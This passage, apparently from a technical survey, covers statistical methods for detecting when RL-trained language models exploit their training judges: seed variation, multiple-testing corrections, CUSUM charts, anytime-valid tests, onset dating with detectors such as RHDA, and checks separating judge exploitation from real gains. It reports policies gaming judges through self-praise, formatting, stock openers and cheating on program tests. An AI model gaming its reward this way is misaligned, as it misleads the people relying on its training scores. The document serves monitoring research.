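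The gap between judges can vary across training seeds even when accuracy is stable. *QLPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 points for accuracy and 1,076 tokens for response length, which averaged 9,256 tokens. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained policies on a safety judge's scores, and two seeds of one Llama policy ended with answers averaging 183 and 283 tokens. If the training judge prefers long answers and the evaluation judge doesn't, differences like these will widen the gap more in some runs than in others, so the relevant measure of seed variation is the spread in how much the gap widens.

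*Jev-as-a-Reward* also shows that two seeds can be too few to identify why a run went badly wrong. In one run that used verdicts from gpt-4o-mini as the reward, the safety score dropped to 0.429 shortly after step 100. The researchers conclude that the cause may be the judge, the seed or both.

A learned judge also has a training seed. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues retrained reward models with new seeds and found that models that did equally well on data similar to their training data could give very different rewards to the outputs of policies under training. Testing a claim about a type of reward model therefore requires training several reward models with different seeds, as well as several policies.

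### Comparing two methods over a few seeds

A plot with one point per run should come before any average. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), the main experiment used seed 42, and a new training method scored 8.6% on single attempts at competition problems, compared with 7.6% for standard GRPO. With the two other seeds, the new method scored lower than GRPO, at 8.3% against 8.4% and 8.2% against 8.7%, so its average advantage was only 0.1 points. With 256 attempts per problem, it scored higher with all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. A team that had trained only with seed 42 would have reported both advantages with equal confidence, because it would not have seen the single-attempt result reverse with the other seeds.

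Training both methods with the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair often makes the comparison more precise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did this with three seeds. For its smaller policy, the two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points across seeds, but the new method's advantage was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the average advantage is about 1.8 to 2.6 points with pairing and 1.0 to 3.4 without it. Pairing isn't always this effective. In the single-attempt results of *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the new method did best with the seed on which GRPO did worst, so the differences varied more than either method's scores.

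The same design suits experiments on hacking. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) paired a benign run with a hacked run for each of five seeds in both mathematics and science, and used the same data order within each pair.

Five pairs are also the fewest that can give a significant result at the 5% level in the simplest exact test. If the method makes no difference, each paired difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that all five are positive is then 1/32, or 3.1%. With three pairs it is 1/8, so the result can't be significant however large the differences are. Zhang (2026) used five seeds in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of incomplete programming tests mentioned earlier, and gives 3.1% as the lowest possible p-value. For the 800-step runs, which had three seeds per condition, Zhang used t intervals with one value per seed. With three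 values, a t interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of about 2. It also assumes the values are roughly normal, so it doesn't suit runs that split into two groups.

To account for variation across both seeds and prompts, a team can bootstrap in two stages. It first draws runs with replacement, keeping pairs together. It then draws prompts with replacement, uses the same prompts for every run, and recalculates the difference between the methods. With three pairs, there are only ten different sets of runs, so the interval will usually be too narrow. If none of five runs collapsed, every draw gives a collapse rate of zero, so the exact upper limit of 45% is better to report.

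When runs differ noticeably, adding runs helps more than adding prompts. Suppose the widening varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 300 prompts measure it within one run with a standard error of 1.44. A single run then estimates the recipe's average widening with a standard error of 3.3 points. Ten times as many prompts would lower this only to 3.0. Five runs with 300 prompts each would lower it to between 1.5 and 2.0, depending on how similar each prompt's widening is across runs.

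## Testing at every checkpoint and dating the start of a divergence

Training with the same recipe more times shows whether it tends to drift. During a single run, a team tests for drift at every checkpoint and may stop at the first bad result, but each test risks a false alarm.

If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), on software that follows objects through video, explains that ordinary tests assume a number of observations fixed beforehand and lose their guarantee if the data determine when to stop.

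The tests in one run are not independent, though. If a team compares 20 later checkpoints with the same starting checkpoint, and luck made the starting gap too small, every comparison will overstate how much the gap has widened. With equal, independent errors at all 21 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 42%. Reusing the same prompts makes the test results even more alike, because a sample with too many prompts on which the gap widens skews every test in the same direction. This lowers the chance of any false alarm, but false alarms then tend to come in long series, so ten significant results in a row may all come from one unlucky sample.

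The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result has to be significant at 0.25%, so the widening must reach 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the earlier example with 300 prompts, the smallest significant widening rises from 2.8 points to 4.4. This correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related.

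### The highest of thirty

Measuring the fall from the best checkpoint creates a related problem, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose 30 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors. The highest score will be about 2.04 standard errors above the true value on average. The last checkpoint's score has no such bias, so the score appears to fall by about two standard errors although nothing has changed. If a team compares the peak with the last checkpoint as though it had chosen both in advance, it will find a significant fall in about a quarter of such runs.

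The bias depends on how many checkpoints are close to the top. With ten such checkpoints, it is 1.54 standard errors. Only errors that differ between checkpoints contribute, so an unusually easy set of prompts, which raises every score, doesn't affect the fall.

### From 31.2 to 28.2

The experiment in *Rubric Dropout* shows how much this matters. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps for 600 steps, two judges graded the policies, gpt-4o-mini for the reward and claude-sonnet-4-6 for evaluation. They graded responses to 1,000 medical prompts from the hardest part of HealthBench and 368 science prompts from another benchmark.

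The table shows the evaluation judge's scores for the runs without the paper's proposed remedy. The peak is the highest score at any checkpoint, and the late mean is the average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medical peak | Medical late mean | Fall | Science peak | Science late mean | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 21.6 |
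| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 |

In the 8B medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72% while the evaluation judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined. Yang and colleagues report that the gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. The 44 is the highest of many values, and the gap averaged 40.3 points over steps 400 to 600.

Noise can't explain the fall in the science score. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 368 prompts has a standard error of 1.3 points. Picking the highest of 30 scores would add about 2.7 points to the peak, but the score fell by 17.1 points. At step 600 it was down to about 46%.

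The medical fall is less clear-cut. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.8 points, so picking the best of 30 checkpoints could account for about 1.6 points of the 3-point fall. Sampling and judging noise probably contribute less than that, because every checkpoint was scored on the same prompts. But if the policy's true score also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected bias would rise to 2.6 points and a 3-point fall would be unremarkable.

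Two other results in the paper suggest that the bias isn't that large. When Yang and colleagues later resumed four of the 8B runs, the scores at the resumption points were within 0.7 points of the originals. Four differences that small suggest an error of about 0.35 points per evaluation, although an error of 0.8 is still just compatible with them. Two medical runs with the paper's remedy also fell by only 1.7 and 1.4 points from their peaks. They had the same prompts, judges and checkpoint schedule as the ordinary run, so choosing the peak should have added about as much to their falls. The ordinary run's evaluation score therefore probably did decline, but by perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 points.

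### Three model sizes, one run each

All three medical scores fell by well over the 1.6 points that choosing the peak might explain. The runs had separate random choices, so a decline peculiar to one run would be unlikely to show up three times. The fact that all six scores fell isn't informative by itself, because a peak can't be lower than a late mean from the same run.

However, the three sizes aren't independent evidence about the judges, because the same two judges graded the same prompts in every run. If all three policies shared a style that the evaluation judge penalized, all three would score lower, and the fixed-bias argument doesn't rule this out.

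Having only one run per condition matters most for the remedy, *rubric dropout*, which removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step so that the policy can't count on any one criterion. For the 4B medical policy, removing about half of the criteria raised the late mean from 23.2 to 26.2, the largest medical improvement in the paper. Yang and colleagues trained only two configurations twice, including this one. Its second run scored 23.1, so that run alone would have shown a drop of 0.1.

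The other configuration with two runs was *block dropout*, which removes similarly worded criteria together. Its runs scored 25.1 and 25.9. The paper compares the later run of each configuration and reports a 2.8-point advantage for block dropout. Comparing the earlier runs would have shown a 1.1-point disadvantage.

Four runs are a small sample, but they suggest that late means vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If so, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points, more than the 2.0-point medical improvement at 8B. The 7.0-point science improvement at 8B is much larger, though nobody has measured how much science runs vary.

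The pattern across conditions supports the remedy better than any single comparison. For each of the six combinations of subject and model size, the paper's main comparison has one ordinary run and two runs that dropped about 30% and about 50% of the criteria. The ordinary run had the lowest late mean in all six combinations, counting one tie, or in five if the second 4B medical run is used instead. If dropout had no effect, the ordinary run would have a one-in-three chance of being lowest in each combination, and about a 2% chance of being lowest in at least five. The pattern doesn't hold for every amount of dropout. Yang and colleagues also tried 20%, 40% and 60% on the 8B medical policy, and the 60% run averaged 27.7 over steps 400 to 540, below the ordinary run's late mean of 28.2.

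A team with only one run can treat large score differences between neighbouring checkpoints as a warning sign that the scores may also depend on the seed. In pretraining, Heineman and colleagues found that the benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most over the last checkpoints also tended to change most when they retrained with another seed (R² = 0.82). If this relation holds in reinforcement learning, steady scores are some evidence that another seed would give similar results.

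### Fixed windows and fresh prompts

A team can avoid the peak problem by choosing which checkpoints to compare before the run. For example, it could compare the average score over steps 200 to 300 with the average over steps 400 to 600. This involves only one test, and selection doesn't bias either average. Averaging the eleven late checkpoints also reduces their independent error by a factor of 3.3.

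Yang and colleagues used steps 400 to 600 for every comparison between runs. They say this window comes after hacking began, but not whether they chose it before seeing the curves. Even if they chose it afterwards, using the same window for every run limits how much it could favour one of them. Comparing a late mean with a peak would reintroduce selection bias, because the peak is picked for being the highest score.

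Averaging over a fixed window of checkpoints can miss drift that starts late in the window. If drift begins at step 550, it affects only three of the eleven checkpoints, so the average shows only about a quarter of the effect.

Confirming a result on fresh prompts doesn't require guessing the timing. A team with 1,000 prompts could use 500 to find the best checkpoint and the other 500 to measure how far later checkpoints fall below it. Luck in the first set of prompts, responses and gradings then doesn't carry over to the second, but using half the prompts makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Splitting the prompts also doesn't remove fluctuations in the policy itself. If the policy happened to be slightly better at step 240 than at steps 220 and 260, new prompts will show that too, so it helps to average neighbouring checkpoints in the second set.

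### A cumulative-sum chart

Fixed comparisons suit a verdict at the end of a run. To raise an alarm during training, a team can use a cumulative-sum chart (*CUSUM*), which adds up small excesses until they are too large to dismiss. Let $z_t$ be the gap at checkpoint $t$ minus the gap expected in a healthy run, divided by its standard error. The running sum is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

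and the team raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is happening. Here is an invented run with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$.

| Step | 220 | 240 | 260 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 340 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess gap, in standard errors | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

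At step 260 the sum is 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, and at step 360 it reaches 4.1 and sets off the alarm. No single gap reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

The chart's sum was last at zero at step 240, so the usual estimate is that the change began between steps 240 and 260. If the change began after step 280, that estimate is too early, because a chance excess at step 260 made the sum start rising.

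*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists two common measures of such a procedure. The *average run length* is the average time before a false alarm, and the *detection delay* is the time taken to detect a real change. With independent normal errors, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, the average run length is about 336 checkpoints, so a healthy training run of 30 checkpoints has a somewhat less than 9% chance of a false alarm. A lasting excess of one standard error takes about 8 checkpoints to detect, and an excess of two takes about 3. Raising $h$ to 5 nearly triples the average run length, to 930, but also lengthens the delay for an excess of one standard error to about 10 checkpoints.

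These figures depend heavily on the expected gap. If the team sets it half a standard error too low, every $z_t$ is half a unit too high on average, which cancels the allowance. A false alarm then comes after about 27 checkpoints on average instead of 336. The expected gap should come from many gradings, preferably from earlier healthy runs or a control run, because the gap may widen in a healthy run too. Errors that persist from one checkpoint to the next also cause more false alarms.

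Judge scores also aren't normally distributed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops versions of the chart that guarantee a minimum average run length without assuming a particular distribution. These charts work for any score with fixed limits, such as 0 to 100.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A stricter aim is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the team checks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor this way. The usual tool is an *e-process*, which is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

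The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the evaluation score is falling. At each checkpoint, it takes new prompts, samples a response to each from the current policy and from an earlier checkpoint, and has the evaluation judge grade both. The team multiplies the stake by 1.2 for each prompt on which the current policy scores lower and by 0.8 for each on which it scores higher, and leaves the stake unchanged for ties. If the policy hasn't changed, lower and higher scores are equally likely, so the expected stake stays at 1. In that case, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1/20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) relies on this inequality so that auditors can stop whenever they like.

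Suppose that at the first checkpoint 60 prompts have lower scores and 40 have higher ones. The stake becomes 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. The same result at the next checkpoint raises it to 56, which is enough for the team to stop the run. A 50–50 split at the first checkpoint would have reduced the stake to 0.13. An ordinary test would have found the 60–40 result just significant at the 5% level, but a test that lets the team stop at any time requires more evidence.

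The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. Reusing responses from the earlier checkpoint would break this, because an unusually good response would make a lower score likely at every later checkpoint. The team therefore needs new prompts at each checkpoint, or at least 3,000 for 30 checkpoints with 100 prompts each. When training data are plentiful, a team could hold back enough prompts for this. The science set in *Rubric Dropout*, for example, has 29,418 prompts with rubrics.

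*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) points out that limiting the chance of any false alarm often delays detection more than limiting how frequently false alarms occur. In the betting scheme, this happens because the stake shrinks during a long healthy period and has to recover before it can reach 20. A CUSUM chart avoids this by resetting to zero. Either method works for a run of 30 checkpoints, but the team should choose one before the run starts.

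### How much evidence to ask for

Whether an alarm should stop the run depends on how common drift is and what each mistake costs. The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are how much more or less likely each outcome is if the policy scores lower on 60% of prompts than if nothing has changed. The stake is therefore also a *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule turns it into a probability:

$$\text{odds of a decline after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

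Suppose one run in five has declined by this stage, so the odds of a decline are 1 to 4 before the test. A stake of 7.5 raises the odds to 7.5 to 4, a probability of 65%. A stake of 20 raises the probability to 83%.

Stopping the run is worthwhile if the odds of a decline exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed decline. With prior odds of 1 to 4, a threshold of 20 is right if stopping a healthy run does five times as much harm as continuing a bad one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold should be 4. For a medical policy that goes straight to users, a missed decline may do much more harm than a false alarm, in which case the threshold should be lower still.

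Different actions can have different thresholds. Grading another 500 prompts takes few resources, so a weak signal is enough to justify it, but discarding a week of training should require much stronger evidence.

The same calculation shows that an uncorrected alarm is weak evidence of a decline. If 20 separate tests would set off an alarm in 64% of healthy runs, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. An alarm then raises the probability of a decline from 20% to at most 28%. Even a high probability that the evaluation score declined would not identify the cause.

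### What smoothing does to the date

Teams often smooth a noisy curve before deciding when a change began. Averaging five checkpoints cuts independent noise by more than half, but it also shifts when the change appears to begin.

Suppose the gap, measured without noise, jumps from 0 to 10 points at step 300, with checkpoints every 20 steps and an alarm threshold of 5 points. The unsmoothed gap crosses the threshold at step 300. The average of the latest five checkpoints is only 2 points at step 300 and 4 at step 320. It reaches 6 at step 340, so an alarm based on the average comes 40 steps late.

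A centred average uses a checkpoint and the two on each side of it. Its value for step 300 is 6 points, which gives the right date, but the team can't calculate it until step 340. With a threshold of 3 points, the centred average would cross at step 280, before the jump.

The peak of the evaluation score is an even less reliable way to date the onset of hacking. In the medical run, Yang and colleagues place it at about step 240, where the evaluation score peaked. But a score stops rising when losses start to outweigh real improvements, so the policy may have begun to exploit the training judge well before that, while still improving in other ways.

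### Onset when the bias is known

Testing a method for dating the start of a divergence requires runs where that start is roughly known. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. Their training score is a quality grade plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature. They tested four kinds of feature: particular words, a three-part format, a friendly closing tone and self-praise. The prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

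Wang and colleagues date the onset using the average gap between the score with the bonus and the score without it, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. They average each signal over five training steps centred on the step in question, and look for the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds. Because any one threshold is arbitrary, they try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most frequent onset across the 12 pairs as the reference, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval.

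| Run | Reference onset | Interval | Width | RHDA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 | 454 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 | 75 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 | 482 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 | 383 |

The last column gives estimates from a detector called RHDA, discussed below.

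The width of the interval depends on how quickly the policy takes up the feature. The three-part format spread slowly, probably because it is hard for a small model. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. A single onset step means little for that run, because the onsets from different threshold pairs differ by up to 142 steps even though the researchers know which feature earned the bonus. A team using two commercial judges has neither a known feature nor a quality grade shared by both scores, so its dates will usually be less certain.

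Five of the researchers also labelled how visible the feature was in 120 responses from before, around and after the reference onsets in four runs, without knowing which period each response came from. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), which shows that people can recognize the features consistently. The published figures don't give the labels by period, so they don't show whether the features became visible at the reference steps.

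These intervals reflect only the choice of threshold within a single run. Retraining with a different seed can move the onset much further. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which policies wrote programs and could cheat on the tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. They ran each of eight training recipes with ten seeds, then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average.

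One recipe had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs hadn't reached half by the end, so their onset was counted as the last step. The other seven had an average error of 27% and a maximum of 45%. If the median onset is step 150, a 27% error is about 40 steps. A single run dates the onset less reliably than the median of five runs.

Onset depends on the training recipe as well as the seed. When Deng and colleagues used a simulator to reorder the prompts, onset came 97% later on average than with four more obvious orders. The simulator was trained on ten runs of a smaller policy, and it predicted the median onsets of the eight recipes with an average error of 11%, better than five real runs of each. The simulator needs a program that can label every response as a hack or not, which is seldom available when the reward comes from a rubric judge. Even without a simulator, the variation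 between runs shows that an onset such as step 240 applies only to the run in which it was measured.

### Reading the logs for the start of hacking

Wang and colleagues used their six hacked runs to test whether a language model can find when hacking began from training logs. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and training scores at each step, but not the bonus or the quality grade. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, counts how often the feature occurs and narrows down when it begins to spread.

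The experiment compared RHDA with a general coding agent, Claude Code, running on several models, and with a simple monitor. The monitor looks at three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. The table sums the errors over all runs in which a detector raised an alert.

| Detector | Steps from reference onset | Steps outside the interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
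| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

With Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA was off by 20 steps per run on average. The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, though its estimate still fell inside the interval. Claude Code with the same model did worse, so the search procedure seems to help. For example, an early version that compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words correctly detected hacking, but dated it to step 631 instead of 116. A person reading logs could make the same mistake by looking only at the latest high-scoring responses.

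These estimates are averages over repeated trials, so they hide the variation between trials. In the four runs where Wang and colleagues measured that variation, the standard deviation was about 8 steps for RHDA and more than 100 for the simple monitor. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. Claude Code with Opus varied by only about 7 steps, but it placed the onset of the format run 180 steps too early.

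A detector can also date the start of a divergence correctly but misidentify the exploited feature. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the 397B version of RHDA dated the start to within one step but described the feature as a format template. A team that acted on this description would have fixed the wrong flaw in its judge.

These results don't give a false alarm rate, because the policy exploited the bonus in all six runs, and a program that always announced hacking would also have detected all six. The appendices show training curves for the two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, but no detector results for them. Wang and colleagues also trained one policy without any bonus on each set of prompts, so they had four runs on which they could have tested for false alarms. Even if the detector had raised no alarms in those four runs, its false alarm rate could still be as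 high as 53%.

The early estimates are somewhat concerning. Claude Code with Haiku put the onset in the HealthBench self-praise run at step 158, about 300 steps before the reference onset, and identified growing length as the exploited feature. Opus put the onset in the format run at step 121 and attributed it to extra formatting. If these runs had ended at step 250, these alerts would probably have counted as false alarms, unless the policies were also exploiting a flaw that nobody had planted.

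A team could measure the false-alarm rate with little extra work by cutting off the logs of hacked runs well before the reference onset and running the detectors on only the first part. That would add six short logs without the planted hack. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of healthy runs set off an alarm, the team would need 59 healthy runs in a row without one.

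## Evidence that the policy is exploiting the training judge

A statistical alarm can show that the gap has widened by more than noise would explain, but not which judge is wrong about the new answers. The policy may be exploiting the training judge, or the evaluation judge may be marking down better answers for their new style. The two explanations predict different results on three further checks.

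| Check | If the policy exploits the training judge | If the evaluation judge errs on the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts settle the disputed verdicts | They mostly agree with the evaluation judge | They mostly agree with the training judge |
| Someone removes the suspected feature and keeps the content | The training judge's score falls | The evaluation judge's score rises |
| A program measures quality without a judge | Quality stays flat or falls | Quality rises |

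The first and most direct check is to sample 100 criteria that the training judge passed and the evaluation judge failed, at both an early and a late checkpoint, and have an expert grade them without knowing which judge gave which verdict. Suppose the expert agrees with the evaluation judge on 80 of the 100 both times, while the disputed criteria grow from 10% of all criteria to 30%. The share of all criteria that the training judge wrongly passed has then grown from about 8% to 24%. Both explanations can also be partly true, and the same sample would show in what proportion.

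### Four runs with two training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most detailed published attempt to separate exploitation from real progress. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each subject they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference reward came from the unanimous verdicts of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

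At every checkpoint they looked at the *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge passed at this checkpoint but had failed at the previous one. Their *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the exploitation rate is 39%. Criteria that split the panel don't count as exploited, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound.

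| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 19% and 28% |

When the medical run with GPT-4o-mini was repeated on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points both times.

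### The same rise with nothing exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria to isolate what training is currently teaching the policy. But a judge that makes random errors also produces new credits when the policy learns nothing, because it may mark the same criterion as failed at one checkpoint and passed at the next.

Suppose 500 criteria stay unmet and 500 stay met between two checkpoints, while the policy learns to meet 100 others. The training judge passes 10% of unmet criteria and fails 7% of met ones, with errors drawn independently at each checkpoint. The panel is always right.

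| Criteria | Number | Chance of a new credit | New credits | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay unmet | 500 | 0.90 × 0.10 | 45 | Rejects |
| Stay met | 500 | 0.07 × 0.93 | 33 | Accepts |
| Become met | 100 | 0.90 × 0.93 | 84 | Accepts |

The exploitation rate is 45/161, or about 28%. If the policy stops learning, the last row disappears and the rate rises to 45/78, or about 58%, only because the same number of random errors is divided by a total with fewer real gains. The judge's error rates haven't changed, and the policy has exploited nothing.

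The real judge's error rates make this more worrying. By the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%. The panel credited the untrained policy with only about 30% of the rubric, so GPT-4o-mini passed about 15% of the unmet criteria and failed about 23% of the met ones. At these rates, a policy that learned nothing would have an exploitation rate of about 63%, close to the 65% in the medical run. The larger policies don't settle the question, since they would show the same rise if they too learned quickly at first and then slowed down.

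### Results that count against random error

The training reward is the best evidence against this explanation. A judge with fixed error rates gives a score of $f + Jq$, so its score stops rising when quality $q$ does. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score stopped improving around step 250, but the training reward kept climbing almost to the end. Random errors at a constant rate can't explain this difference, so either the training judge had become more lenient towards the policy's answers or the panel had become harsher.

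The panel's later fall of 1.9 points out of 100 is too small to establish with 300 prompts, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a fourth model, GPT-4.1, grade the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations using the physicians' rubrics. The scores below are out of 100.

| Step | Trained on GPT-4o-mini | Trained on GPT-OSS-120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
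| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 27.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 3.5 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 3.9 |

The first policy's score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 1.5 points, which is 19% of what it had gained (the paper's text gives 25%). That fall is also small given the error expected from 1,000 prompts, particularly as it is measured from the highest of ten scores. The 3.9-point gap between the two policies at the last step doesn't depend on choosing a peak, and it is well beyond the error from prompts. But there was only one run with each judge, and the repeated runs in *Rubric Dropout* suggested that the difference between two single medical runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so part of the gap could be due to the seed.

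HealthBench also makes it less likely that the panel had simply become harsher, because another judge working from other rubrics saw no improvement either. The panel and GPT-4.1 might share a dislike of long answers. However, answers also became 2.8 times as long in the run with the stronger judge, and both the panel and GPT-4.1 gave that policy higher scores as it trained. (In the run with GPT-4o-mini they became 4.1 times as long.)

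The stronger judge's run also provides a rough test of whether slower learning alone raises the exploitation rate. That policy's HealthBench score hardly changed after step 300, yet its exploitation rate stayed at or below 21%. One reason could be that the policy writes new responses at every checkpoint, and some meet a criterion that the previous response happened to miss, which produces correct new credits even when the policy isn't improving.

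With error rates of 5% and 3% for the stronger judge, an exploitation rate of 21% without learning requires about 70 of 1,000 criteria to become met by chance in each window, and another 70 to become unmet. With the same turnover, the weaker judge's error rates of 10% and 7% give an exploitation rate of 31%, and the higher error rates calculated from the 30% figure give a little under 40%. Both are far below 65%. This estimate is only suggestive, because it assumes that the stronger judge's policy had stopped learning and that the two policies' answers varied equally from one sample to the next.

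A simpler statistic, the share of *all* criteria that the training judge passes and the panel rejects, avoids most of the problem. With fixed error rates, this share is $f(1-q)$, which stays level when learning stops and falls when the policy improves. If it rises while the panel's score is flat or rising, the error rates have changed.

### Errors that run one way

Yang and colleagues track this share as the *overclaim fraction*. In their 8B medical run without dropout, it averaged 40.4% over steps 400 to 600, almost the same as the 40.3-point gap between the two judges. The gap is the overclaim fraction minus the share of responses that only the evaluation judge passes, so the second share must have been small. In their breakdown of the responses at step 600, it was at most 3.1% in every run.

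Some asymmetry in the disagreements is inevitable because the training judge passed 72% of the rubric criteria and the evaluation judge passed 28%. If their verdicts were unrelated, about 8% of criteria (0.28 × 0.28) would be passed by the evaluation judge but failed by the training judge. The observed share was only 3.1%, so the evaluation judge rarely passed a criterion that the training judge had failed. The two judges seem to have applied similar standards with very different strictness.

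The asymmetry rules out errors that are equally common in both directions, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. It could come from either a training judge that gives too much credit or an evaluation judge that gives too little. Yang and colleagues describe it as over-crediting by the training judge, but that description assumes the evaluation judge is right.

The kind of criterion in dispute can help show whether the policy is exploiting the training judge. From their four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each case in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

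| What the training judge did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% |
| Treated something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the exact claim | 29.4% |

GPT-5.4 is a member of the panel and was instructed to explain why the training judge "was fooled", so its explanations can't show that the training judge was wrong. The first group is easier to settle than the others, though. Every judge had instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met all its parts, apart from lists of examples. If a criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, a person can check whether the reason is there.

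The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors. So the policy doesn't seem to have found a single trick. It may have learned to write answers that touch on more of what a rubric is likely to ask for, which gives a lenient judge more near misses to accept. This is still exploitable judge error, but a team wouldn't find it by searching for one telltale phrase.

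### Removing the suspected feature

Other policies exploit a feature that is easy to identify. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened that way. Counting how often a less obvious feature occurs, such as headings or a confident tone, isn't enough to show exploitation, since better answers may also contain more headings. The team has to remove the feature, keep the content and have the judge grade the result.

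Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this into a routine test. For each response, a program makes five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the length within 5%. It makes another five that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to the key information. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average losses in the judge's score, the test statistic is

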